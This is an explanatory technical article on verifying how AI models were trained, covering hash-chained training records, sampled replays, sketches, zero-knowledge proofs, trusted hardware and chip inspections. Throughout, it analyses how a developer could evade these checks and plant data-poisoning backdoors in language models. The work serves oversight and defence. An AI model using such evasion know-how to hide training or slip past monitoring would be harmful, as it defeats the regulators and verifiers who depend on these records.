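Other schemes record each update as it happens. Every record contains a hash of the one before it, so changing one record would change all the hashes that follow. A prover could still invent a whole chain afterwards, unless an outside party receives the records, or at least their hashes, during training.

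A chain also doesn't show that the recorded steps were computed correctly. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that records the documents in each batch, a commitment to the new weights and the model's validation results, but doesn't check the computation. At the other extreme, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) attaches a cryptographic proof of correctness to every step. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma compromise by recording every update with little overhead and recomputing a small random share of them, 1% in most of the tests.

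### One update, step by step

The prover runs a small program, the recorder, alongside its training software. An opening record fixes the starting weights and optimizer state, the training function, a random number used only for this run, and the first signing key. The recorder then handles each update as follows:

1. It takes fingerprints of the current weights, the optimizer state and the batch that the prover declares.
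2. The prover's software performs the update, and the recorder takes fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. The recorder computes a number between 0 and 1 from the previous record and the new fingerprints, using a secret that the prover can't see. If the number is at most 0.01, it replays the update.
4. In a replay, it restores the old state and runs the declared function on the declared batch. It compares the fingerprint of the resulting weights, the complete optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with the originals.
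5. It signs the results, together with the hash of the previous record and the public key for the next one. It then replaces the signing key.

The prover has to commit to the result of an update before learning whether the recorder will replay that update. Replacing the key each time prevents someone who steals one midway through the run from using it to rewrite earlier records.

The recorder does not monitor the data going into the chips, so only a replay will reveal whether the prover declared one batch and trained on another.

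Replays run on the prover's own hardware, moments after the original update. Training therefore only has to be deterministic on that hardware, which adds far less overhead than matching results across different chips. The prover also doesn't need an archive of checkpoints. The software copies the optimizer state to ordinary memory during each update, and if a replay is due, it recovers the old weights by subtracting the update from the new ones.

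The recorder stores the training function as a compiled program with no outside inputs and measures its size. This partly guards against programs that copy the next checkpoint from a hidden file. A small program has no room for such a file, so the prover would have to supply the file's contents through the batches, whose fingerprints are in the record.

The developer's software can send the records to a verifier during training. The verifier checks the signatures and confirms that each update starts where the last one ended. It also checks that the recorder chose its replays properly and that they passed, and looks for the finished model among the recorded checkpoints. In the tests, one processor core could do this with a constant amount of memory.

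### How a projection limits hidden changes

Hashing all the weights after every update can be slow, and it cut Open-1B's training speed by 22%. Liu and Sharma's recorder hashes a much smaller set of numbers, called a sketch. The recorder makes the sketch by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix, which turns every row into a short list of weighted sums.

Suppose a row has two weights, *a* and *b*, and the sketch keeps one sum, 0.6a + 0.8b. Changing *a* alone changes the sum. To hide a change, the prover has to alter both weights in the right proportion, for example by adding 4 to *a* and subtracting 3 from *b*, since 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. In general, with a random projection that keeps *l* sums, a hidden change must alter at least *l* + 1 weights in every row it affects. If a row has 4,096 weights and the sketch keeps 41 sums, about 1% as many, the minimum is 42 weights.

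An undeclared change therefore either shows up in the sketch or affects more weights, which makes the comparison of one random weight in step 4 more likely to detect it. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so Liu and Sharma rely on experiments to show that the sketch also works with rounding.

### What the guarantee covers

They prove two guarantees, both of which assume that the recorder works as intended. An honest record always passes. A record with at least *k* false updates passes with a probability of at most ε^k, where

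ε = 1 − p × g / N

Here *p* is the chance of a replay, *g* is the smallest number of weights a hidden change can affect, and N is the number of weights in the model. The formula leaves out the negligible chance that someone breaks the underlying cryptography.

For false updates that any replay would expose, such as those that alter the sketch or the optimizer state, the limit is simply (1 − p)^k. With p = 1%, this gives:

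| False updates | Chance that the record passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

The recorder replays 1% of the updates however long the run is, so a given number of false updates is as likely to go undetected in a long run as in a short one.

The full bound is much weaker. For a model with 2 billion weights and a minimum of 42 altered weights, it gives

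ε = 1 − 0.01 × 42 / 2,000,000,000 ≈ 1 − 2 × 10^-10

Even with a million false updates of this type, the bound allows a 99.98% chance that the record passes, so it guarantees almost nothing against tiny changes tailored to the sketch.

Most dishonest training would change nearly every weight, and would almost certainly fail the single-weight comparison in any replay. To avoid detection, the prover would have to make only small edits in a few rows and leave the optimizer state exactly as honest training would. Liu and Sharma tested such edits on selected parts of a 100-million-weight model. The edits that the sketch missed had almost no effect on the model's output.

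A more practical weakness is that a prover can concentrate its cheating in a few updates. Liu and Sharma spread the altered data in their tests evenly over the run. They detected additions, removals and substitutions with near certainty at the rates that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. If a prover packed all its undeclared data into five updates, the record would pass about 95% of the time. It is unclear how well a backdoor planted this way would survive the rest of training.

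The prover could also repeat the whole run until the recorder happens not to replay any false updates. To prevent this, the verifier allows only one attempt per registered run and counts an aborted run as a failure. Liu and Sharma also argue that cheating this way would be impractical because it would take 100 full training runs on average. By their own bound, it would take that many only if there were about 460 false updates. With 100 false updates, it would take about three runs on average, so the rule against second attempts is essential.

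That rule would be hard to keep for a large training run because hardware failures can interrupt it many times. If the verifier lets the prover resume from a saved checkpoint, the prover can stage a failure whenever a false update is about to be replayed. The verifier would then have to check whether failures coincide with replays suspiciously often.

### Tests on models with up to 2 billion weights

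Liu and Sharma tested the system on GPT-style language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training the largest model, which was split across two GPUs, took at most 1.19 times as long as usual and needed at most 1.11 times as much memory. Recording did not change the training. In a short run of the smallest model, the loss was identical with and without recording.

These overheads are low compared with Open-1B, which took more than five times as long to train, although that project also made its results reproducible on other hardware. But the measurements covered only 100 million tokens of training, and the multi-GPU tests used only two GPUs. The low overhead also depends on favorable conditions, such as GPUs spending much of their time waiting for data from each other, which lets the recording software do its copying while they wait.

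The sketch's random matrix is public because the verifier needs it to check the finished model. A prover can therefore search for changes to the model that the sketch won't reveal. To test this, Liu and Sharma took a 100-million-weight model and trained it to change its output on one set of short texts as much as possible, while keeping the sketch and its output on another set the same. They also removed from every update the part that would alter the sketch.

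The sketch still detected every reported modified model. The attack also worked poorly, because keeping the sketch stable made it harder to change the output on the target texts without damaging the rest.

In exact arithmetic, the sketch would have missed all these changes, since the attack removed every part of them that could affect it. Detection presumably relied on rounding errors that built up during the attack and on a tolerance of about one part in 100,000. A verifier who needed a looser tolerance might miss the changes. The experiment suggests that the sketch can detect simple attacks on a small model, but a skilled attacker who planned for rounding might avoid detection.

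### A recorder on the prover's own machine

The recorder runs on a computer that belongs to the prover, the party it is meant to check. The recorder contains secret keys, and the prover can study its code indefinitely. Liu and Sharma protect it by obfuscation, which means scrambling the code so that someone who can read and run it still can't work out its secrets. They assume that the prover cannot forge the recorder's behavior, copy its code for use elsewhere, or modify it without invalidating the record.

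*How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021) distinguishes two attacks that such software has to withstand. In key extraction, the attacker finds the secret key, which would let the prover sign any training history it liked. In code lifting, the attacker takes the working program out of its surroundings and uses it to sign data without needing the key, so a prover could feed the recorder invented values from a run that never took place. Either attack would defeat the scheme, however many updates the recorder supposedly replayed.

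Software of this type has a poor record. A contest in 2021 invited programmers to hide a key inside a program that produced signatures with ECDSA, a widely used standard. *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (Barbu, Beullens and colleagues, 2022) reports that attackers broke all 97 entries within 35 hours. Many failed because of basic mistakes. One team could break 60% of the entries by finding two inputs for which the program had used the same secret random number. Attackers also broke all 47 entries in 2024, although the strongest lasted almost five days. One team broke 46 of them, according to the scoreboard of the WhibOx contest (2024).

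The contests are indirect evidence, because entrants had to publish their source code and keep their programs small and fast. The recorder also checks its own code and the training software around it, so an attacker has more to get past. But a developer who wanted to hide a training run would have a much stronger motive than a contestant competing for a $600 prize.

Liu and Sharma tested the software's security with the AI model Kimi K3 rather than a professional audit. They gave the model a copy of the software and asked it to produce a valid record for a model trained on undeclared data. It had not succeeded after eight hours. That rules out very easy attacks, but the best contest entries took longer than that to break.

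The assumed attacker is also weaker than many real ones. It controls the training script, data, memory and storage, but only with an ordinary user's privileges. A company or state that owns the cluster also controls the operating system and hardware. The fast version could help honest researchers back up their claims and could deter casual cheating, but a regulator or rival state should not rely on it.

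The formal version replaces obfuscation with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and produces a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. There would then be no hidden key for the prover to steal. But *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (Gassmann, Chaliasos et al., 2025) found that such machines are orders of magnitude slower than ordinary processors. The 19% overhead applies only to the obfuscated version. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke et al., 2026) also found 14 previously unknown bugs in six leading zero-knowledge virtual machines.

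### Looking up training data in the record

Even when a developer publishes its model, data and code, outsiders have trouble confirming that the model was trained with that data and code. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, reviewed the available methods and concluded that users still have to take the developer's word for it. They found that proof-of-learning is too easy to cheat and that zero-knowledge proofs of training require too much computation.

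Liu and Sharma's records let outsiders look up particular texts. Besides hashing each batch as a whole, the recorder computes a short hash for every run of L consecutive tokens:

hash = (d₁ × a^(L−1) + d₂ × a^(L−2) + … + d_L) mod p

where d₁ to d_L are the tokens, written as numbers, *a* is a fixed base and *p* is a large prime. The recorder can slide this window along the text cheaply, because moving it by one token takes only a small correction to the previous hash. Anyone who has a text can compute its hashes and search for them in the record.

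What this can establish depends on what the developer has published:

- If the training data and weights are open, a verifier can check that the developer used the declared data and nothing else. It can catch both undeclared additions and false claims that something was left out.
- If only the weights are open, a verifier can check that a particular text, such as a benchmark question, was not in the training data. It can't check the dataset as a whole.
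- If the model is available only through an online service, the verifier can't confirm either claim, because it has no weights to match with the record.

A search finds only exact matches. A developer who paraphrased or translated the benchmark questions before training on them would leave no matching hashes if no run of L tokens survived. The hashes also reveal some information, since an outsider could use the same search to learn whether a developer had trained on a particular leaked document.

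The record also doesn't show where the starting weights came from. The verifier receives these weights, and Liu and Sharma assume that it would notice if the prover had hidden information in them. The verifier can easily check random weights generated from a known seed. If the starting weights come from an earlier model that is being fine-tuned, the developer would also need a record of that model's training, as in the chain of trust that Jia and colleagues proposed.

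### Checking only the output layer

A human auditor can check updates during training without relying on a recorder, if the trainer is willing to share the weights and data. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes proof-of-training-steps, a way to do this that takes little compute. The method is meant for a supervisor who suspects that someone on the team is planting a backdoor.

The trainer performs one update and reports the new weights, the batch and the settings. The auditor starts from the same old weights but recomputes the change only in the output layer, the part of a language model that turns internal calculations into a score for each possible next token. The auditor then measures the distance between its version of that layer and the trainer's, and rejects the update if the distance exceeds a threshold based on the variation between the auditor's own honest runs.

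To compute an update, the software runs the whole network forward to get the loss, then works backward from the output to find the gradients. The auditor needs the full forward pass, which is about a third of the work, but can stop the backward pass almost immediately. So in the best case, checking an update was about three times as fast as performing it.

Seddik and colleagues tested this while fine-tuning four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. They planted backdoors that made the models refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones when a trigger appeared. In three of the models, the attack was detectable from the output layer when 10% of the examples in a batch were poisoned, the lowest rate they tried. In Llama 3.2-1B, it was detectable there only at 50%.

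The refusal backdoor also worked best in Llama. With 10% of the examples poisoned, the trigger caused a refusal 56% of the time on average, compared with 16% to 43% in the other models. With 25% poisoned, this rose to 88%, but that was still too little poisoning to detect from the output layer. Checking a few more layers made the attack easier to detect but was slower.

The method also caught a trainer who ran up to three extra poisoned updates and reported only one. It worked less well when the auditor checked several updates at once, because the auditor keeps the earlier layers fixed while the trainer's version of them changes.

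Seddik and colleagues acknowledge that the trainer and auditor need identical hardware, and that they have not tested pretraining, reinforcement learning or larger models. More seriously, the auditor never checks the earlier layers. A trainer who knows which layers go unchecked could compute an honest update for the output layer and a poisoned one for the rest. This would pass the test, and the auditor would begin the next check from the poisoned weights. None of the simulated attacks used this method. Liu and Sharma's sketch covers every weight matrix, so a trainer can't evade it by moving the changes to another layer.

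### Training without the recorder

Neither scheme covers training on machines without the recorder. A developer could record one run faithfully while training a second model on such machines. The first run's chain would still have no gaps, because its records refer only to each other.

A developer could also copy a recorded checkpoint to another cluster and continue training there. Anyone with the resulting weights would see that they matched nothing in the record, but a company that offers its model only as an online service doesn't release them.

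## Proving training without showing it: zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware

Anyone who re-runs a training segment needs the prover's weights and data, even inside an isolated cluster that both sides trust. The prover can avoid sharing them by providing a cryptographic proof that it did the training correctly, or by training on chips that sign a statement about the software they ran.

The cryptographic option is a zero-knowledge proof of training, which Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, define as follows. The prover publishes a commitment to a dataset D and another to a model M. It then proves that it knows data and weights that match these commitments and satisfy

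M = Train(D)

where Train is a public training algorithm. The verifier learns that this is true, but nothing else about D or M. It does have to know the algorithm in order to check the proof. Developers often treat their training methods as trade secrets too, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out, so "zero knowledge" overstates what they can keep to themselves.

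### Turning an update into equations

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and predicts w × x for an input x whose correct answer is y. If the loss is half the squared error, one update consists of four equations:

prediction = w × x

error = prediction − y

gradient = error × x

new w = w − learning rate × gradient

With w = 2, x = 3, y = 5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction is 6, the error is 1, the gradient is 3 and the new weight is 1.7. The prover commits to all these numbers and has to show, without revealing them, that they satisfy the equations. In a real network the letters stand for large matrices, and every layer adds its own equations for the forward and backward passes.

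These proofs use polynomial commitments instead of an ordinary hash, which the prover can open only by revealing the whole file. For example, the polynomial 3 + X encodes the list 3, 4 because it equals 3 at X = 0 and 4 at X = 1. It also has a value at every other point. Once the prover has committed to the polynomial, it can prove the polynomial's value at any one point and keep the rest hidden.

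Most of the work in training is adding up products in matrix multiplications, and a method called sumcheck lets the verifier check such sums with little computation. Suppose the prover has committed to the list 3, 4, encoded as the polynomial 3 + X, which equals 3 at 0 and 4 at 1. If the prover falsely claims that the list adds up to 8, it has to send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 8, such as 3 + 2X. The verifier picks a random number r and asks for the committed polynomial's value there. The true value is 3 + r and the false polynomial gives 3 + 2r, which agree only if r = 0. The verifier typically has about 2^255 numbers to choose from, so it will almost certainly catch the false claim. Longer lists need polynomials with more variables, and each round of the protocol halves the number of terms left to check, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds. Random masks keep the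 exchange from revealing anything about the numbers.

Some steps in a network are neither additions nor multiplications. One is the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), the prover commits separately to each number's size and sign. For −3, the size is 3 and the sign is recorded as 0, so the output is 3 × 0 = 0. The same sign determines whether the gradient passes through in the backward pass. For more complicated functions, such as the exponentials in a language model's attention layers, provers use lookups. The prover and verifier agree on a public table of valid inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used appears in the table.

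### From one update to a whole run

A proof of a single update is of little use unless the committed weights at the end of that update are the starting weights of the next. The verifier also should not have to receive and check tens of thousands of separate proofs.

Every update repeats the same equations with different numbers, and Sun and colleagues exploit this repetition. The prover stacks the matrices from many layers and updates and proves one random combination of the equations. If any equation in the stack is false, the combination will almost certainly be false too. They tested this on an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 10 million weights. Proving the layers and updates one after another took 49 seconds per update on an A100 GPU. Stacking the layers within each update reduced this to 6.2 seconds, and stacking 16 updates reduced it to 0.84 seconds. Larger stacks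 saved no more time because the GPU ran out of memory, but they made the proofs smaller. With 1,024 updates in a stack, the commitments and proof came to about 9 kilobytes per update.

Kaizen, which Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, links the proofs into a chain. The proof for each update also shows that the previous update's proof was valid, so the last proof covers the entire run. That proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to verify, however many updates came before. Creating the proofs is slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that proving each update of VGG-11, an image classifier with 10.1 million weights, takes 882 seconds.

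Scaling these figures to the run of 78,000 updates from the proof-of-learning experiments shows the trade-off. At the speed of Sun and colleagues' system, the prover would need about 19 hours, and the verifier would receive about 680 megabytes and spend four hours checking them. At Kaizen's speed, the prover would need 2.2 years, but the verifier would finish in a fraction of a second. The comparison is rough because the networks and hardware differed.

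### From a thousand weights to billions

The first practical system for such proofs, by Sanjam Garg and colleagues in 2023, handled only logistic regression, a simple model that computes a probability from a weighted sum of its inputs. Srivastava and colleagues report that the original tests, on about 262,000 data items with 1,024 values each, took 72 seconds per pass over the data and produced a 350-megabyte proof. When Liang and colleagues re-ran the published code on their own machine, proving took 600 seconds and committing to the model took another hour.

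Within about a year, researchers went from about a thousand weights to 10 million. They then reached billions by proving an easier kind of training. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove the forward pass, backward pass and update for low-rank adaptation, a popular way to fine-tune language models that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, rank-8 adaptation trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The proof must still cover computation with all the original weights, but the prover can commit to them once and reuse that commitment at every step.

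Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, tested this system, since renamed VeriLoRA, on an A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Proving one fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens took 253 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights and 327 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verifying the proofs took 40 and 47 seconds, respectively. The larger proof would not have fit on the 40-gigabyte version of the chip.

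*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports faster proofs, at 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, and combines them into one certificate for the run. The certificate also covers rules about the data, such as quotas for particular sources. But Xia and colleagues' comparison lists no model size for these results, so they are hard to compare with the others.

### Proving a result instead of the training

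Liang and colleagues get around the cost of proving updates by leaving them out. Their system, zkLLMPoT, proves how well a finished model does on a test. The steps come in an order that prevents the prover from preparing for it:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as the average loss on a text, and what result is acceptable.
2. The prover commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor reveals the test texts.
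4. The prover runs the committed model on them and proves that the reported result is correct.

The proof covers one forward pass, so proving takes the same time whether training lasted an hour or a year. For four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and a test of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds. For a model with 13 billion weights, it took 131 seconds. Checking the proof always took less than half a second. Liang and colleagues got these totals by adding up benchmarks of the separate operations, so a complete proof may take longer.

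This is a much weaker statement than M = Train(D). Suppose a developer says it trained a model further on biomedical papers. In earlier research that Liang and colleagues cite, such training lowered the loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor could test for a similar drop, which would be good evidence that the model had learned from biomedical text of some kind. The test would not show which papers the developer used, how much computation the developer used or what else was in the data, and a developer who had stolen the model would also pass.

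The proof doesn't even establish that the result required a large model's computation. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps the declared architecture and number of weights but chooses weights that make the computation equivalent to a much smaller model's. Proofs of correct execution still pass. The test result would be real, but a regulator couldn't use the declared size to estimate how much computation went into training.

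The table puts the systems side by side. The last row proves an evaluation, and the others prove training.

| Year | Model | Weights | Unit proved | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Logistic regression | 1,000 | One pass over the data | 72 to 600 seconds | 350 MB |
| 2023 | Image classifier, fully connected | 10 million | One update | 0.9 seconds | 9 kB |
| 2024 | Image classifier, VGG-11 | 10 million | One update | 882 seconds | 1.6 MB for the whole run |
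| 2025 | Language model with adapter | 7 billion | One step on 2,048 tokens | 253 seconds | Not given |
| 2026 | Language models | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | One test on 512 tokens | 41 to 59 seconds | 17 to 20 MB |

### Why rounding gets in the way

The equations in these proofs use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, like hours on a clock. Training uses floating-point numbers, which the chip rounds after nearly every operation. The equations are built from addition and multiplication, so they can't express rounding directly.

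Provers therefore convert everything to fixed-point numbers. Sun and colleagues multiply each value by 2^16, or 65,536, and round it to a whole number, so 0.5 becomes 32,768. Multiplying two such numbers gives a result 65,536 times too large, so the prover must divide and round again. It must also prove that it rounded correctly by showing that the discarded remainder was between 0 and 65,535. A training step contains a vast number of these proofs.

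A dishonest prover can exploit this wrapping. If the prime were 101, 60 + 50 would come to 9, and a huge error could look like a tiny one. Real systems use far larger primes, but a prover can still look for inputs that make the numbers wrap. Melissaris and colleagues prevent this by making the prover show that every intermediate value stays within its proper range. They found that earlier proofs of training had left gaps of this kind. Their system trains ensembles of decision trees, and the fixed-point version matched the accuracy of the ordinary one to within 1%.

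The developer would have to train in the proof's number format from the start. If the developer trains in floating point and converts only for the proof, the proof describes a slightly different computation from the one that produced the weights, and the differences grow over a long run. Nobody has shown that a frontier language model would train equally well in that format.

Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, take the opposite approach and build the rounding into the proof. The verifier chooses a tolerance, Δ, and the method supplies a smaller one, Δ₀. If C(x) is the exact result of the computation and y is the prover's claim, then:

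- The verifier always accepts an honest prover if |y − C(x)| ≤ Δ₀.
- It rejects any prover with high probability if |y − C(x)| > Δ.

The method gives no guarantee between the two tolerances. Earlier proofs certified that the prover had followed a particular rounding procedure, with no direct guarantee about the exact answer. Here the prover and the verifier can both compute approximately. The difficulty was stopping a cheating prover from shrinking an error a little in every round until it fell below the tolerance. Das and colleagues do this by setting the tolerances backward from the input, so that a large error in the output stays detectable at each layer.

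The result is so far purely theoretical and doesn't yet fit neural-network training. It covers computations made of additions and multiplications, so functions like ReLU would need approximations. The guaranteed gap between the tolerances is also enormous. The number of binary digits separating Δ₀ from Δ grows at least in proportion to the number of layers times the logarithm of the computation's size. For 100 layers and 10^13 operations, that product is about 4,300, while language models train with 16-bit numbers or smaller. Either the honest prover has to compute far more precisely than any AI chip does, or the verifier has to accept a uselessly wide tolerance. The bound may be far from the best possible, and a better one would make the method more interesting.

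Even then, a tolerance would bring back a problem that re-execution has and exact proofs avoid. A prover could nudge every update in a chosen direction and stay within Δ, as in the attacks that *OVIG* demonstrated.

### What a frontier run would take

Proving is slow partly because the prover works with numbers of up to 256 bits, while AI chips get their speed from multiplying numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The prover must also commit to every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step of the 7-billion-weight model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which is possible on one chip only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

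They put the overhead of that step at 11,100 times the ordinary computation. This is hard to reconcile with the 253 seconds they measured, because it implies that an ordinary step takes 0.023 seconds. Low-rank adaptation needs about four operations per weight per token, since it skips the gradients of the frozen weights:

4 × 7 × 10^9 × 2,048 ≈ 5.7 × 10^13 operations

An A100 performs at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so the step must take at least 0.18 seconds. At a more typical 40% of full speed, it would take 0.46 seconds, and the overhead would be

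253 / 0.46 ≈ 550

Perhaps the ordinary step they timed covered only part of the model. If the proof covered only the same part, the higher ratio could still be right. The system's developers report a figure of about 1,000, so a range of 550 to 11,100 seems fair.

A run of 10^26 operations would keep 100,000 H100s busy for about 29 days at 40% of full speed. Proving every update on the same chips would take

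29 days × 550 ≈ 44 years

or about 890 years at the higher ratio. Both figures are optimistic in some respects. They assume that the work divides perfectly among the chips and that newer chips speed up proofs as much as they speed up training. Full training also changes all the weights, so the prover would need a new commitment after every update.

Better hardware and software will help, but speeding up one part of a proof often speeds up the whole much less. In one system that Xia and colleagues reviewed, sumcheck became eight times as fast, but the complete proof became only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. Another project used the matrix units in GPUs to run 36 times as fast as ordinary GPU code, though not on an AI model. The same speed-up here would reduce 44 years to about 15 months, which is no longer absurd but still too long for most purposes.

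The prover can save much more by proving only a random sample of updates. Two earlier systems, VeriML and zkMLaaS, already do this for smaller models. Xia and colleagues propose a version for large ones, in which the developer commits to its intermediate states during training and proves selected steps later. For a run of 78,000 updates, proving 60 of them would require

60 / 78,000 × 550 ≈ 0.42

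or 42% as much computation as the training itself. At the higher ratio, it would take 8.5 times as much as training. The sample would be as good at exposing false updates as re-running the same 60, but the verifier would see neither data nor weights.

The commitments would add only about 4% to the computation for each update. Liang and colleagues needed roughly 130 seconds on an A100 to commit to a billion weights. At that rate, committing to a trillion weights and the optimizer's two running averages for each weight would take about 108 hours of A100 time per update, compared with about 2,900 hours to compute the update itself.

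### Training inside protected hardware

Trusted hardware avoids nearly all of this computation by asking the verifier to believe a chip. The general name for the technology is confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works on a current system with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Applied to training, the process would run as follows:

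1. At start-up, the processor hashes the software that it loads into a protected virtual machine. This hash is the measurement.
2. The processor signs the measurement with a key that traces back to its manufacturer, and the GPU issues a similar signed report. Together they form the attestation.
3. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the measurement with the hash of software it has already approved. The GPU releases its keys for the session only after the chain of signatures checks out.
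4. During training, the hardware encrypts the virtual machine's memory and the links between the chips. The machine's owner can't read the contents, and the hardware detects tampering with the memory.
5. At the end, the training program hashes the data, settings and final weights, and signs the hashes with a key that exists only inside the protected environment.

The verifier then has a signed statement that a known program turned certain data into certain weights, without having to see the data or the weights. The attestation identifies the program but does not show that the program does what the developer says, so someone still has to read the code.

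The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, and the company Mithril Security built an early prototype in 2024. The prototype used a security chip to produce a signed certificate that tied a model's weights to the code and data used to produce them.

Two systems from 2026 keep most of the training outside the protected environment. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* certifies differentially private training on older GPUs that have no confidential mode. This kind of training limits how much each example can influence an update and adds random noise, so that the model reveals little about any one person's data. A protected processor holds the weights, the optimizer state and the source of the noise. An ordinary GPU computes the gradients, and the processor recomputes a random sample of them to check that they are correct.

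*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) commits to the values passed between blocks of the network during fine-tuning, then re-runs randomly chosen blocks in protected hardware. Xia and colleagues report that this slowed training by 11% to 36%. For a model with 14 billion weights, it also stored 179 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 training examples. At that rate, a million examples would fill roughly 90 to 150 terabytes, so storage may be a bigger obstacle than the slowdown.

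The recorder in Liu and Sharma's scheme could also run inside a protected environment. Without one, it depends on scrambled code to hide its keys from the prover.

All of this relies on the chip maker. Anyone with the manufacturer's signing keys could forge an attestation for a run that never happened, and a flaw in the chip's design could let the owner alter a protected program. Researchers have also shown physical attacks on this kind of hardware, which is a serious weakness here because the prover usually owns the machines and can tamper with them in private. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, conclude that trusted hardware is suitable only where the parties can accept such assumptions about its operator.

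### Which one to use

| | Proof of every update | Proof of a test result | Attested training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added cost | 550 to 11,100 times the training | About one to two minutes per test | 11% to 36% in one system |
| Whom or what to trust | The cryptography and its software | The cryptography and its software | The chip maker and the machine's physical security |
| What it establishes | The committed weights follow from the committed data | The committed weights achieve a certain result | A chip signed a statement about the program, data and weights |

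Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trusting a manufacturer, but the software has to implement the mathematics correctly. While testing a reworked version of a public prover for language models, Xia and colleagues found that someone could change the model's weights and the proof would still pass, because the code did not tie the weights to the claim. A verifier would want several independent teams to examine such software before relying on it.

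Many of these systems also use elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. A prover with such a computer could then open an old commitment to different data. Hash-based commitments would probably resist this attack. When Xia and colleagues compared the two types on one block of a language model, the hash-based proof was about seven times larger but took a third less time to produce. The two versions also used different number systems, which may account for some of the difference.

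Attestation is probably good enough for a company that pays someone else to fine-tune a model. The provider has little to gain from a physical attack on its own servers, and the customer may already trust NVIDIA and Intel with its data. A regulator could accept attestation from most developers but would want stronger evidence from one it suspected of hiding a forbidden run.

Between rival states, the chip manufacturer's nationality matters. Intel and NVIDIA are American companies, and a Chinese verifier would have to believe that the US government had not obtained their signing keys. A cryptographic proof would suit both sides better because each could check it with its own software on its own chips. At present, such a proof is practical for a sample of updates at most, and only if the developer trained in a format that the proof can handle.

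## Finding computation that was left out of the record

A developer can prove every update of one training run and still keep a second run secret. To rule out a secret run, a verifier has to account for what each of the developer's chips was doing instead of starting from the model.

### Fingerprints on a sample of chips

In Shavit's proposal, the chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) briefly freezes the chip at random moments and copies the weights in its memory. This happens once every ten days on average. Developers spread a large model over many chips, so each chip holds only some of the weights, but these are distinctive enough to identify the run. The copy goes into the developer's own storage. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy, and either keeps it on the chip, where nothing else can overwrite it, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.

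For every hash, the developer must later produce the copied weights and a transcript of the training that led to them. The verifier tests the transcript as described in earlier sections and then checks whether the run broke any rules. A secret run leaves hashes that don't match any declared transcript.

An owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its security features, so inspectors also have to examine some chips in person. They confirm the serial number, read the stored hashes and look for physical tampering. To choose chips at random, they need a complete list of each developer's chips. Shavit would compile this list by tracking chips from the factory onward. Inspectors need to examine only a sample, because a single chip used in a forbidden run is enough to reveal the run.

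Suppose that the rules forbid training beyond about 10^25 operations. At the speed Shavit assumes for an H100, that is the work of 314 chips for a year. If a developer owns 100,000 chips, a chip picked at random has a 0.314% chance of having taken part. The chance that it logged at least one hash during a given month is

1 − e^(−0.1 × 30) ≈ 95%

so each inspection has about a 0.3% chance of finding evidence. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip, inspectors need to examine 771 chips a year.

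Finishing sooner would not help the developer much. To do the same work in a month, it would need about 3,800 chips at once. Inspectors would have less time to find one of them, but each inspection would be 12 times as likely to find one, and the number of inspections needed would hardly change.

The calculation assumes a training run of at least twice the permitted size. A hash logged before the model passed the limit doesn't show a violation, since the developer could have stopped training at that point. The table gives the number of inspections a year for limits of different sizes.

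| Limit, in operations | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 (Google's PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Large runs are therefore much easier to catch than small ones. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could monitor the whole world for runs of 10^25 operations, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and 1,000 inspections per inspector a year. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

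Shavit acknowledges that the firmware has no simple way to distinguish neural network training from climate models and other scientific programs, which the same chips can also run. Until it can do so, some chips have to be exempt from logging, and the guarantee covers only the chips that the developer lets the verifier monitor. Many chips already in use also lack the necessary security features.

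### Matching chip time to declared workloads

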